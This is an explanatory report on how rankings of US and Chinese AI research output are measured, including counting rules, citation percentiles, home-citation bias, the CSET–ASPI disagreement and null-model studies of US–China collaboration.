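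Whole counting has also been used in policy forecasting. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the ratio of China-authored to U.S.-authored highly cited (top 1%)* asked people to predict that ratio for AI papers three years ahead. Under a September 2021 clarification, a US–China paper counts for both countries, which pulls the ratio towards 1. The organisers later voided the question because the dataset was no longer available.

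A percentile also needs a comparison group. An AI paper could be among the most cited 10 percent of AI papers or of all computer science papers. If AI papers attract more citations than other computer science papers, more than a tenth of them will rank in the top 10 percent of computer science. The Allen Institute for AI's *China May Overtake US in AI Research* criticised another study for comparing AI papers with all of computer science, because other areas could interfere with the result.

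CSET ran into the same problem when it compared its results for 2018 to 2022 with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). CSET found more highly cited papers from the United States in both machine learning and natural language processing. ASPI found more from China in machine learning and similar numbers in natural language processing. ASPI calculated citation percentiles among the papers its keywords found, while CSET calculated them across whole subject fields. They also used different databases, counting rules and methods for finding papers, so the comparison can't show how much of the disagreement comes from whole counting.

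The most recent check on the top 10 percent is Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, a public chart that uses OpenAlex and whole counting. It allows three years for citations to accumulate, ends in 2022, and shows China ahead.

### China and the top 1 percent of all science

Researchers disagree about whether to normalise by field when identifying the top 1 percent of cited papers. Leydesdorff and colleagues found the United States far above the expected 1 percent and China below it from 2000 to 2010. *A discussion of measuring the top-1% most-highly cited publications* (Wagner, Zhang and Leydesdorff, 2022) reached a very different result for 2019. It identified the most cited 1 percent of all articles, reviews and letters from that year in the Web of Science, without adjusting for field. A paper needed 38 citations by March 2021 to qualify.

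| Papers from 2019 | All papers | In the top 1 percent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 504,695 | 8,422 | 1.67% |
| United States | 492,448 | 7,959 | 1.62% |
| European Union (27 countries) | 536,932 | 6,074 | 1.13% |
| World | 2,041,287 | 20,413 | 1.00% |

China's lead over the United States is not statistically significant. Field-normalised comparisons from the National Science Board and a European report had put the United States ahead. The three regions' totals in the top 1 percent are whole counts and add up to 22,455, about 2,000 more than the number of papers in the top 1 percent, even before other countries are counted. Papers with addresses in two of the three regions were nearly twice as likely to reach the top 1 percent as the average paper from any one of them.

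Wagner and colleagues give two reasons for not normalising by field. Databases assign papers to fields by journal, which misplaces many of them, and the usual method divides by the mean of a very skewed distribution. The journal problem affects both average scores, such as the MNCS, and top-percentile shares. The problem with means matters less for top-percentile shares, which rank papers within a field and need no mean. Leydesdorff and Wagner had used field-normalised percentiles in the earlier study.

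However, David Campbell of Science-Metrix, the firm that wrote the technical documentation for the Board's indicators, pointed out that an unadjusted ranking favours fields where researchers cite heavily, so a country can lead because of what it studies. Both sides have a point, and the 2019 result is best taken as evidence that the two countries were close and that their order depended on the method.

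Wagner and colleagues also report that fractional counting lowers the American share more than the Chinese one. However, they compare fractional, field-normalised figures with whole counts that are not normalised, so both the counting method and the normalisation change. In Waltman and van Eck's data, where only the counting method changes, China's top-10-percent share falls more than the American share.

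### Citations from home

Researchers tend to cite people from their own country, so a country with many researchers can collect many citations without much influence abroad. No counting rule removes this weakness of citation counts. In *Paper tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) measured the tendency using 202 million citations to 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading journals between 2000 and 2021. Domestic citations made up 57.2 percent of the total for China and 37.1 percent for the United States.

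Size alone would produce a high figure, so Qiu and colleagues compared it with what size predicts:

home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − its share of the world's publications

China had about 15 percent of the publications and so a home bias of 42.3 percentage points, the largest of any country. The United States had about 21 percent and a bias of 15.9 points. China's bias was the largest in 18 of the 20 fields, and it persisted after adjusting for geographic distance and language.

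They then reduced each country's home citations to the number that its size predicts. China ranks second by raw citations, with 16.9 million against more than 81 million for the United States. After the adjustment, China keeps about 58 percent of its citations, or roughly 10 million, and the United States keeps about 84 percent, or roughly 68 million. China falls to fourth, behind the United Kingdom and Germany.

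The adjustment is probably too severe in some respects, since it removes every home citation above the benchmark, even when researchers cite nearby colleagues because they work on the same problems. However, Qiu and colleagues found that, in countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to concern the same topic as the paper cited. They did not try to establish why.

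The citation counts split credit by address, so whole counting does not explain the Chinese result. Whole counting would make the comparison more lopsided because of joint papers. If a paper from Beijing cites a US–China paper with equal numbers of addresses on each side, fractional counting gives China half a home citation and the United States half a foreign one. Whole counting would give each country a full citation, so American papers would seem to have more readers abroad partly because some of their authors work there.

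The evidence for AI is more limited. CSET found that highly cited Chinese AI papers received 35 percent of their citations from outside China, and that the American papers still led in international citations. China publishes so much AI research that a high domestic share is to be expected, so the remaining 65 percent doesn't measure bias. Qiu and colleagues studied journals and left out the conferences where many AI researchers publish.

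Counting papers at those conferences gives a measure that doesn't depend on who later cites them. CSET counted papers at 13 top AI conferences and found that China's share grew from 13 percent in 2010 to 31 percent in 2019, while the American share slipped from 55 to 51 percent. In 2019, the two countries were level in the top 5 percent of papers by citations, but the United States had more than one and a half times as many papers at the leading conferences. Home citations could explain some of the difference between the two measures, and so could Chinese researchers sending more of their good work elsewhere.

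## Checking a published ranking

Most people who see a ranking of paper counts don't see the records behind it, but they can still check much of it with the publisher's method note, a few published totals and some arithmetic. The disagreement between CSET and ASPI, a think tank that ranks countries in dozens of technologies, is a good example. Both compared American and Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022 in machine learning and in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, and both took the top 10 percent by citations.

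### The two results

Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues (2023), in *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, credited China with 33.20 percent of the world's highly cited machine learning papers and the United States with 17.93 percent, a ratio of 1.85. In natural language processing, the United States had 25.73 percent and China 23.57 percent. They also published paper counts, so readers can calculate the size of each lead. Their search found 526,738 machine learning papers, of which 56,602 counted as highly cited, so China's lead is about 8,600 papers. In natural language processing, only 4,539 papers counted as highly cited, so the American lead is about 98 papers.

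CSET put the United States ahead in both subjects, so the two organisations disagree about which country leads in machine learning but only about the size of the American lead in natural language processing.

CSET also found that China produced more highly cited AI papers overall in those years, although it trailed in these two branches. The mix of subjects may explain part of this contrast, since ETO's *The state of global AI research* describes Chinese researchers as focusing more than American researchers on robotics and especially computer vision. The method may also contribute, because CSET identified AI papers overall with a trained classifier but identified papers in the two branches by predicted field of study.

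### Four differences between the counts

CSET lists four differences between its analysis and ASPI's.

| Choice | Gaida and colleagues | CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Web of Science, 98.7% of papers in English | Six merged sources, including Web of Science, arXiv and CNKI |
| Way of finding papers | Keyword searches of titles and abstracts | Predicted fields of study |
| Credit for a joint paper | Equal shares for the authors | Full credit for each country |
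| Comparison group for citations | Papers the search found, year by year | Subject fields |

The effect of the counting rule is the easiest to estimate. Whole counting favours the United States here, as it did in the recounts. In computing in 2018, China kept 91 percent of its whole count under fractional counting and the United States kept 76 percent. At those rates, whole counting would cut China's lead from a ratio of 1.85 to about 1.5. If China kept 91 percent here too, the United States would draw level under whole counting only if it kept 49 percent or less. Foreign institutions would then have to supply more than half the authors on the average highly cited American paper, including the papers with no foreign authors. Highly cited papers are more international than most, so the true effect may be larger than this estimate, but the counting rule almost certainly did not reverse the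 machine learning result by itself.

In natural language processing, the same rates would raise the American lead over China from a ratio of 1.09 to about 1.3. Under whole counting, ETO now credits the United States with 5,187 highly cited papers in this subject from 2019 to 2024 and China with 3,864, a ratio of 1.34. The counting rule could account for most of the difference between near parity and a clear American lead. But the years, database and method of finding papers also differ, so the close match may be a coincidence.

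The machine learning result is most likely due to how the papers were found. A keyword search of abstracts can pick up any paper that uses a neural network, including work that is mainly about medicine or engineering. The machine learning set is the largest of ASPI's 44 and holds almost a quarter of all the papers in the study. ETO predicts a paper's fields by comparing its text with Wikipedia articles about each field, which probably favours papers about machine learning itself. If Chinese researchers write more of the applied papers, a keyword search will favour China. An effect of this size is possible, since the choice of papers alone reversed the ranking of the two countries in Schoeberl and colleagues' comparison.

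The comparison group also depends on the search. ASPI counts the top tenth of whatever papers its keywords return as highly cited, so a broader search lowers the citation threshold. Suppose a search finds 10,000 papers, of which 1,000 count as highly cited. If looser keywords add 1,000 uncited papers, 1,100 papers will qualify, and the extra 100 will all come from just below the old threshold. China usually does better under a looser threshold, so adding poorly cited papers would probably help it. CSET compared papers within subject fields but does not specify how broad the fields were, so it is hard to tell which country gained from that choice.

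The choice of database could favour either country. CSET's corpus adds preprints from arXiv, where American addresses outnumber Chinese ones, and Chinese-language papers from CNKI. Gaida and colleagues, by contrast, counted only citations from within the main Web of Science collection, partly to exclude lower-quality journals whose authors might favour papers from their own country. Including CNKI could add citations to Chinese work, which would make CSET's American lead harder to explain.

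### What the comparison can isolate

CSET changed all four choices at once, so its result can't show which of them changed the leader in machine learning. Four choices with two options each allow 16 counts, and the two organisations have published two of them.

CSET could probably have run several of the others. Its corpus included Web of Science at the time, so it could have limited the count to ASPI's database, split the credit by author, or ranked citations within the set of papers it found. Changing one of these at a time would have shown how much each one mattered. That has since become harder because CSET's corpus lost its Web of Science data, and with it about 7 percent of its publications, according to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*. ETO found the loss fairly even across regions and fields.

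Nobody outside ASPI can repeat its keyword search, because Gaida and colleagues withheld the terms so that countries and organisations could not manipulate later editions. The worry is reasonable, since authors could add the terms to their abstracts. CSET accepts that an organisation may occasionally be justified in withholding details of how it collects data to protect its sources, but thinks this should rarely stop the organisation from describing its analytic methods. A publisher that keeps its terms secret could still test them against a set of papers known to belong to the subject and publish the results. CSET recommends that test for any keyword search.

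There is some evidence in CSET's own data that such reversals can occur without a switch between whole and fractional counting. CSET put China ahead in highly cited AI papers from 2018 to 2022, while ETO, using the same corpus, put the United States ahead for 2017 to 2022, by 36 percent to 31. Both used whole counting, but ETO's figures covered only papers with an English title or abstract, its window began a year earlier, and the corpus had changed in the meantime. Differences like these were enough to change the leader.

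### A second measure from ASPI

ASPI also ranks countries by H-index, the largest number h for which a country has h papers with at least h citations each. For machine learning papers from 2019 to 2023, ASPI credits China with 36.5 percent of the highly cited papers and the United States with 15.4 percent. On the H-index, the United States is first with 248 and China second with 235.

ASPI's *Methodology* calls a technology "too close to call" if the leader depends on the measure used. By that rule, machine learning was too close to call, even though China had 2.4 times the American share of highly cited papers. China can have far more papers in the top 10 percent and still trail slightly on the H-index, because an H-index of 248 depends on a few hundred extremely well-cited papers, while the top 10 percent contains tens of thousands.

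Gaida and colleagues report using fractional credit for all their metrics, but their worked example of an H-index uses ordinary citation totals, so it is unclear how joint papers affect the H-index. If each country gets full credit for a joint paper, a very highly cited US–China paper can raise both countries' scores.

Zhang (2023), in *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality*, argues that ASPI gives too little weight to the influence of journals and authors. Zhang also argues that other methods put the United States well ahead in many fields. One is co-citation analysis, which looks at the papers that later authors cite together. These methods probably measure how central a country's work is to a field. A country could be less central and still produce more highly cited papers, so Zhang's argument limits what ASPI's shares can show but doesn't prove them wrong.

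### ASPI's tracker since 2023

ASPI still uses Web of Science, equal shares for authors and the top 10 percent, but its list of technologies and the years it covers have changed. In 2023 China led in 37 of 44 technologies. The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), an article on ASPI's commentary site, gives China the lead in 66 of 74, using papers from 2020 to 2024. The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*, on the 2026 update, raises the number to 69, using papers from 2021 to 2025. The list of technologies grew between the first two editions, and China led in eight of the ten added in 2025, so the rise from 37 to 66 is partly due to the longer list.

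The list stayed the same in 2026, when China moved ahead in natural language processing. ASPI also raised machine learning to a "high" risk of technology monopoly. That rating requires the leading country to have at least three times the highly cited output of the runner-up and at least eight of the world's top ten institutions. In 2023 machine learning was rated "low", with a ratio of 1.85 and seven Chinese institutions in the top ten.

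China's gains are probably real, but ASPI's ratings can also change for other reasons. In the 2024 edition, ASPI improved its search terms and split the University of California, which it had counted as one institution in 2023, into separate campuses. This changes which institutions reach the top ten, even if nobody publishes a new paper. The 2026 ranking also includes papers from 2025, which have had little time to collect citations, while Poleg's chart of highly cited papers allows three years.

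ASPI and ETO still have different leaders in natural language processing, but they cover different years, and ETO's whole counting favours the United States. At the 2018 computing rates, fractional counting would shrink ETO's American lead from 1.34 to about 1.1. The two countries seem to have been close in this subject, with China gaining.

According to *Research*, ASPI's page of frequently asked questions, readers now need a licence for most of the tracker. Only three technologies are free, and neither machine learning nor natural language processing is among them. ASPI plans to add 2026 papers in June 2027 and to keep refining its search terms.

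### Reading the method note

Anyone checking a ranking should begin with the method note, which ought to cover everything an analyst needs to record, from the database and its date to the number of papers with no known country. The publisher should also explain there what has changed since the last edition. Two more questions concern credit and citations:

- Who gets credit for a joint paper, and does the same rule apply throughout? ASPI splits an author with two institutions between them in its rankings, but uses only the first institution when it tracks researchers' careers.
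- What group does a percentile refer to? ASPI's note defines a highly cited paper as one in the top 10 percent of all papers published that year, which could mean all of science. The published totals settle the question, because 4,539 is about 11 percent of the 40,987 natural language processing papers. The figure is slightly above 10 percent because of ties.

ETO provides a good model because it illustrates the credit rule with worked examples in its documentation and warns users not to use these data to judge which country is "ahead" overall.

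The reasons given for a counting method also deserve checking. ASPI defends fractional credit partly on the grounds that it better predicts which individuals will win Nobel Prizes. That evidence is about scientists, so it only indirectly supports ranking countries the same way.

### Recalculations that need no new data

Adding up the country shares can show which counting rule an analyst used. ASPI's country shares of all machine learning papers from 2019 to 2023, including an entry for other countries, add up to 99.9 percent, as they should under fractional counting.

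The gap between two countries' fractional credit also helps show whether whole counting could reverse their order. If the leader has r times the other country's fractional credit, whole counting can reverse the order only if the leader's ratio of fractional credit to whole count is more than r times the other country's. For ASPI's machine learning result, r is 1.85, so a reversal is very unlikely. For natural language processing in 2023, r is 1.09, so a modest difference in foreign coauthorship could have decided the order.

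A similar test works for papers with no country. ETO's 5,187 highly cited American papers in natural language processing are 26 percent of the total, so the total is about 20,000. The American lead of 1,323 papers is about 7 percent of that. If fewer than about 7 percent of the papers lack a country, the United States would still lead even if all of them were Chinese.

Whole counts also limit the number of US–China papers, which can't exceed the smaller country's count of 3,864. The two countries together therefore produced between 5,187 and 9,051 different papers.

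### Fragile results and signs of trouble

Near ties are the results most sensitive to the counting method. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives China and the United States about 26 percent each of highly cited papers on autonomy, which includes self-driving cars. If fractional counting reduced the two countries' credit at the 2018 computing rates, China would be about 20 percent ahead. Ratings with a cut-off can be sensitive too. In ASPI's 2023 edition, China's share in advanced data analytics was 2.02 times the runner-up's, just above the 2 needed for a "medium" rating. The rating would have been lower if the runner-up had received slightly more than 1 percent more credit.

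Some features of a ranking should make a reader look more closely:

- Shares add up to more than 100 percent, but the publisher presents them as slices of world output.
- The shares come from a whole count but add up to exactly 100 percent, which hides the joint papers.
- The publisher gives no rule for joint papers, or no count of them. ASPI explains how it divides a joint paper, but its method note gives no total for joint papers.
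- Someone has added whole counts for several countries together. ASPI lets users build their own groups, which is safe with its author-level credits but would not be with ETO's whole counts.
- A trend combines separate editions, or the database has changed.

ETO's figures for highly cited AI papers are an example of the last problem. ETO gave the American share as 36 percent for 2017 to 2022 and now gives it as 24 percent for 2019 to 2024, while China's share rose from 31 to 33 percent. Both periods include 2019 to 2022. If those four years make up half of the newer set and the American share in them was still between 33 and 36 percent, the share for 2023 and 2024 would have to be 12 to 15 percent, which is about the American share of all AI papers. A fall that steep is hard to believe, so revisions to the data probably explain part of the difference. An analyst who wants a trend should take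 every year from the same edition.

### A template for reporting a comparison

CSET advises analysts to put caveats beside results throughout a report and to avoid sensational wording or conclusions that go beyond the papers they studied. It also considers a comparison of American and Chinese output incomplete without the two countries' joint papers. The table below applies this advice to ETO's figures for natural language processing.

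| What to report | Highly cited natural language processing papers, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|
| Papers covered | English-language papers in ETO's corpus, top 10% by citations for each year |
| Whole count | United States 5,187, China 3,864 |
| Fractional count | Not in the ranking; the ratio might be about 1.1 |
| US–China joint papers | Not in the ranking; between 0 and 3,864 |
| Papers with no country | Some, but the ranking gives no number |
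| Result with another threshold | All papers: China 34,592, United States 29,753 |

An analyst with access to the records could fill in the missing entries and write the result like this:

> Of N highly cited papers in this database, A list an address in the United States and C list one in China. J papers list both and appear in both totals. Dividing each paper equally among its authors gives the United States X papers and China Y. U percent of the papers have no known country. The order of the two countries does (or does not) change with the counting rule, the citation threshold or reasonable assumptions about the papers with no known country.

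The verb should match the counting method: a country "took part in" papers under whole counting and "received credit for" them under fractional counting. If the order changes under any of these tests, "the two countries are close" is more accurate than "leads". If the order stays the same under all of them, the strongest claim should be "leads in highly cited papers in this database".

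## Measuring how closely American and Chinese researchers work together

National totals don't show how many papers American and Chinese researchers write together, so analysts have to count the joint papers. How close the collaboration seems still depends on what they compare that count with. The number of joint US–China AI papers increased severalfold between 2010 and 2021. In the last few of those years, joint papers became a larger share of American papers and a slightly smaller share of Chinese ones. They also fell further below the number expected from the two countries' other partnerships.

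All of this can happen at once, as in this invented example. In it, a tie is one paper shared by two countries, and a country's number of ties is the sum of its papers with each foreign partner.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| American ties with all countries | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chinese ties with all countries | 800 | 2,000 |
| Ties of every country, added up | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| US–China papers | 150 | 300 |
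| US–China papers as a share of American ties | 15% | 15% |
| US–China papers as a share of Chinese ties | 19% | 15% |
| Expected US–China papers | 200 | 500 |
| Actual papers as a share of expected papers | 75% | 60% |

The number of US–China papers doubles. It stays the same as a share of American ties, but falls as a share of Chinese ties and of the expected number. The expected number is how many there would be if countries chose partners purely in proportion to how active those partners are. In the earlier year, the United States has a quarter of the world's ties, so the expected number is a quarter of China's 800 ties, or 200.

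### The number of joint papers

Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022) reported 9,660 US–China AI papers for 2021, five times as many as in 2010. The United States and the United Kingdom, the pair with the next most papers, had 3,560. The US–China count had fallen slightly from its 2019 peak. Raymond Perrault, who co-chaired the AI Index, said it was unclear whether the cause was a lag in the data, a temporary disruption or a more fundamental change.

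The next edition of the index suggests a lag or some other revision of the data. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this edition put growth in joint papers at about fourfold from 2010 to 2021 and at 2.1 percent from 2020 to 2021, the slowest since 2010. This implies that the number did not fall in any year, so the decline after 2019 had disappeared. ETO found growth of about 3 percent from 2020 to 2021. The latest year in any count of joint papers is probably the least reliable, because recent records often still lack addresses.

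More recent totals are hard to connect to this series. *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (The National, January 2025) used ETO's data to report more than 46,000 joint papers over the previous decade, more than for any other pair of countries. If Stanford HAI's original figures were on the same basis, 2019 to 2021 would account for about 29,000 of those papers, and the other seven years would average about 2,400 each, not far above the roughly 1,900 implied for 2010. The two counts most likely cover different sets of papers, so joining them into one trend would be misleading.

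The number of joint papers also depends on the definition used. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) counted a paper only if its last author worked in one of the two countries and a coauthor worked in the other. A paper by researchers in the US, China and Britain would not count if the researcher in Britain was listed last. By this definition, the study found fewer than 1,000 joint papers a year before 2010.

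By any of these counts, the United States and China are each other's main partners. Using data up to 2024, Digital Science found that China was the strongest AI collaborator of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In AI safety research, China also overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American researchers and has kept that position, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025).

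Even a country's largest foreign partner may coauthor only a small share of its papers. Most American AI safety papers have no foreign coauthor, and AlShebli and colleagues describe US–China papers as a small fraction of each country's AI output. People can therefore stress cooperation by citing the ranking of partners, or separation by citing the fraction.

### Shares of American and Chinese papers

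Collaboration between American and Chinese researchers can be measured as a share of either country's output, and the two shares can follow different trends. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) covers 496,577 papers published between 1990 and 2021 in 41 AI conferences and 139 journals. American researchers became increasingly likely to coauthor papers with colleagues in China, while the rate at which Chinese researchers coauthored with colleagues in the United States has declined slightly since 2017.

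Each country's rate is the number of joint papers divided by that country's total papers, so the American rate divided by the Chinese rate equals the ratio of Chinese papers to American papers. The American rate therefore rises relative to the Chinese rate whenever China's output grows faster than America's, however the number of joint papers changes. If joint papers grow by 10 percent in a year when American papers grow by 5 percent and Chinese papers by 20 percent, the American rate rises and the Chinese rate falls, even though joint papers increased.

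The choice of database affects the Chinese rate more than the American one. The Chinese-language papers that ETO's corpus misses probably have few foreign authors, so leaving them out shrinks China's total but removes hardly any joint papers, which makes China look more collaborative than it is. According to *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics*, the documentation for ETO's collaboration data, ETO also omits any year in which two countries have fewer than 25 joint papers. This should not affect US–China papers on AI as a whole, but it can leave gaps in the data for smaller partners.

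Li and colleagues used a third denominator, all international collaboration. They studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. For 2020 to 2024, the US–China pair had the largest share of any two countries, at about 12.4 percent. The share was about 15 percent in research on the web and information retrieval, but only about 8 percent in machine learning. This kind of share can fall when two other countries start working together, even if American and Chinese researchers write as many papers together as before.

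### Papers and pairs of authors

The unit of counting can also reverse a trend. Li and colleagues measured international collaboration across all countries in two ways, and the results suggest different conclusions about how AI research is changing.

The first measure was the proportion of papers with authors in more than one country, which rose in most of the five subfields studied. In 2020 to 2024 it reached 40 percent in computer vision and 38 percent in research on the web and information retrieval. In natural language processing it rose from 11 to 31 percent over the whole period.

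The second measure was the proportion of pairs of coauthors who work in different countries. A paper with four authors has six pairs, and if one of the four works abroad, three of those pairs are international. This proportion rose and then fell in every subfield, usually peaking between 2010 and 2014. Li and colleagues suspect that the main cause is a recent decline in academic exchange between China and the United States.

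Larger teams could produce part of the same pattern. If one of n authors works abroad, the share of author pairs that are international is 2 ÷ n, which falls from 50 percent with four authors to 25 percent with eight. In the subfield that Li and colleagues label "AI", the average number of authors rose from 2.5 in 2000–2004 to 4.5 in 2020–2024. Many teams may have kept their foreign partner and added more colleagues at home, which would change how research is organised without any withdrawal from collaboration.

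Machine learning is the clearest case of decline because both measures fell there. The proportion of international papers dropped sharply in 2020 to 2024, and only 5 percent of author pairs were international. Li and colleagues connect this with the low US–China share of 8 percent. That figure covers only one period, so it is weaker evidence of a decline than US–China figures for several periods would be.

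### Comparing joint papers with chance

Shares still don't show whether two countries work together more or less than expected, given how active they are. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) use two of France's partners to illustrate the problem. In 2021, Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France, and Tunisia wrote 52. Those papers made up about 5 percent of Italy's joint papers but almost 15 percent of Tunisia's, so France was a much more important partner for Tunisia than for Italy.

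Their solution was a null model, a randomised network in which only the countries' overall activity determines who works with whom. They went through the following steps:

1. They took 1,992,760 AI articles from 1990 to 2021 in OpenAlex, after removing articles without any information on where the authors worked.
2. For each year, they built a network in which every country is a point and the weight of the link between two countries is the number of papers they wrote together.
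3. For each country, they recorded the number of partner countries and the total weight of its links.
4. They generated 500 random networks for each year. These keep every country's number of partners and total weight the same on average, and are otherwise as random as possible.
5. They averaged the weight of each link over the 500 networks to get an expected number of joint papers, and calculated the standard deviation, which measures how much the weight varies from one random network to another.
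6. They compared the actual number with the expected number:

z = (actual joint papers − expected joint papers) ÷ standard deviation

A z-score of 2 means the number of papers two countries wrote together was two standard deviations above the expected number. A negative score means they wrote fewer than expected.

The model that produces the random networks gives each country i two numbers. One, xᵢ, mainly governs how many partners the country has, and the other, yᵢ, how many papers it writes with them. The probability that countries i and j write at least one paper together is

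p = xᵢxⱼyᵢyⱼ ÷ (1 − yᵢyⱼ + xᵢxⱼyᵢyⱼ)

and the expected number of papers is p ÷ (1 − yᵢyⱼ). Gallo and colleagues solved for the values of x and y that reproduce the real totals for all countries. They then repeated the whole procedure for citations, counting how often papers from one country cite papers from the other in either direction.

Researchers in the United States and China have written more AI papers together than researchers in any other two countries since 2008, and the number has grown steadily. But the expected number was larger and grew faster, so the pair's z-score gradually fell between 2000 and 2021, as did its z-score for citations. Gallo and colleagues conclude that the two countries have been moving apart since the 2000s, long before recent restrictions.

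They also mapped the links with an average z-score above 2 from 2017 to 2021. The United States had such links with 46 countries on several continents. China had 17, mostly with neighbours or countries with long-standing friendly ties, such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The United States and China had no such link with each other.

### How much depends on the null model

The US–China result depends on what the null model assumes would be normal. The expected number of joint papers is calculated from each country's international papers and excludes papers written entirely at home. A falling z-score therefore means that American and Chinese researchers work together less than their activity with all foreign partners would suggest. This is a narrower finding than Gallo and colleagues' statement that the partnership has lagged behind what the two countries' research output would predict.

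In the main model, p is close to 1 for two countries as active as the United States and China, which makes the standard deviation almost as large as the expected number of joint papers. Even if the two countries wrote no papers together, their z-score would be only about −1, so a shortfall could never reach the two standard deviations that Gallo and colleagues require for a significant link. For these countries, a z-score of −0.4 means that they wrote about 40 percent fewer joint papers than expected.

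Gallo and colleagues recognised that the main model makes z-scores small, because a country's total varies from one random network to the next, so they checked the result with two other methods. The first uses regression to remove the variation caused by the changing totals. The second, local rewiring, keeps every total fixed. It picks two joint papers at random, say one between the United States and China and one between France and Japan, and swaps the partners to give one paper between the United States and Japan and one between France and China. Repeating the swap many times randomises the network. The gap between the United States and China widened under all three methods.

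Unlike the main model, the alternatives are sensitive to the number of papers. When totals are fixed, the standard deviation usually grows more slowly than the expected number, often roughly as its square root. If two countries write 80 papers when the model predicts 100, and the standard deviation is 10, the z-score is −2. If they write 800 when the model predicts 1,000, and the standard deviation is about 32, it is −6.3. The countries are 20 percent below expectation in both cases, but the second z-score is about three times as far from zero. Growth in AI research could therefore have made these z-scores fall without any change in how the countries chose partners.

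Since the main model doesn't have this problem and gives the same direction, the downward trend to 2021 is probably real relative to this kind of baseline. What caused it is much less clear, because the baseline ignores several ordinary reasons for working together or apart:

- Distance, language and history play no part in the model, although China's significant partners are mostly nearby countries or old allies. A model that allowed for distance would expect fewer US–China papers.
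- Hong Kong counts as a separate place. Papers between Beijing and Hong Kong therefore add to China's foreign ties and raise the expected number of US–China papers.
- A country cannot be its own foreign partner. In a random network, this pushes the most active countries towards one another, so the expected number for the two largest is very high.

The last point may explain why Gallo and colleagues found that the countries with the most AI papers were mostly diverging from one another. The most productive members of the European Union were also diverging, though few people would describe France and Germany as rivals in an AI race. The model doesn't make all large countries diverge, however, since the United Kingdom and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China over the same period.

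Other findings from the study depend more on the method. In the main model, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel grew closer to both the United States and China, and Gallo and colleagues see them as bridges between the two. With local rewiring, no country grew closer to both. The researchers trust the main model more because nobody knows how many swaps are enough to randomise a network, and local rewiring rarely accepts a swap between two heavily weighted links. If the US–China link was not fully randomised for this reason, local rewiring would understate the gap between the actual and expected numbers. This makes the US–China result more credible, but it remains uncertain whether the bridge countries exist.

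### After 2021

Most of these series stop in 2021, before ChatGPT and the growth in AI research that followed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend to 2025, using 1.4 million Web of Science papers. They divide the period into a Western-led network from 2000 to 2009, China's rise as a second centre from 2010 to 2016, a peak in collaboration amid political strain from 2017 to 2021, and what they call "strategic bifurcation" from 2022 to 2025. China publishes the most papers, while the United States remains more influential in the structure of the network.

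Zhang and colleagues agree with Gallo and colleagues that the network has two centres, but their dates differ. Zhang and colleagues place the peak of collaboration in years when, by the null model, the United States and China had already been drifting apart for more than a decade. Both can be right, since the amount of joint work can peak while falling further below what the model predicts. Zhang and colleagues attribute the changes increasingly to political intervention, but dividing a history into phases shows only when patterns changed, and explaining why requires other evidence.

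US–China collaboration also followed a different trend in AI than in other sciences. Across all fields, US–China papers peaked in 2019 and then fell markedly, mostly in engineering and the natural sciences, according to an OECD analysis described in Research Professional News' *US-China research collaboration has dropped rapidly since 2019*. Japanese government analysts, whose figures ETO discusses, found that US–China papers fell 5 percent in 2021, while international papers in general rose 7 percent. In ETO's data, US–China AI papers grew 3 percent that year, though much more slowly than the field as a whole.

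Evidence since then suggests that the two countries are working together less. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* argues that they are separating in research on critical technologies, while China's ties with other countries have so far mostly levelled off. Chuang (2026), in *China's research ties weaken*, describes Chinese researchers moving away from international collaboration as the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States expand theirs. Both accounts cover research in general or many technologies together, so they are only indirect evidence for AI. A Chinese index report for the first quarter of 2026, described in Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), puts international collaboration between institutions in AI papers at 29.9 percent. That figure covers all countries, so it doesn't show how collaboration between the United States and China has changed.

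Wu, Esposito and Evans (2025) used machine learning to estimate who led nearly 6 million papers with coauthors in two countries, counting as leaders those who conceived, designed or supervised the research. Among the leaders of US–China papers in all fields, the share based in China rose from 30 percent in 2010 to 45 percent in 2023. A count of joint papers can't show this shift, and a fractional count would show it only if China's share of the authors also rose.

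### The impact of joint papers

AlShebli and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of whether joint work produces better AI papers. They used 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021 and measured impact by citations in the first two years. A simple comparison would be unfair because joint papers have larger teams, and Chinese papers with an American coauthor more often have a last author at one of the world's 100 most influential AI institutions.

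They therefore matched each group of American-led papers that had a Chinese coauthor with American-led papers that had none but were from the same year, with the same number of authors and a last author at the same institution. They did the same for Chinese-led papers. Chinese-led papers with an American coauthor received more citations than their matches throughout the period. For American-led papers, having a Chinese coauthor made no difference to citations in the first decade but was associated with significantly more citations in the last five years.

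Selection is the main rival explanation. Good researchers may find foreign partners more easily, and a laboratory may invite a foreign partner onto its most promising project. In either case the joint paper would have done well anyway. AlShebli and colleagues compared papers with the same last author and found that the joint papers still received more citations. The whole difference therefore can't come from better laboratory heads collaborating more, but the same head may save the best ideas for joint projects, or the coauthors abroad may be stronger than the ones at home.

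They also tested whether the difference came from researchers citing their own country. The pattern remained after they dropped US citations of American-led papers and Chinese citations of Chinese-led papers. However, this test still counts citations from the partner's country. An American-led paper with a coauthor in Beijing keeps all its citations from China, where the coauthor's colleagues work and researchers cite each other heavily. China's AI output also grew quickly in the same years that the advantage for American-led papers appeared. Dropping citations from both countries would show how much of the advantage comes from citations in the partner's country.

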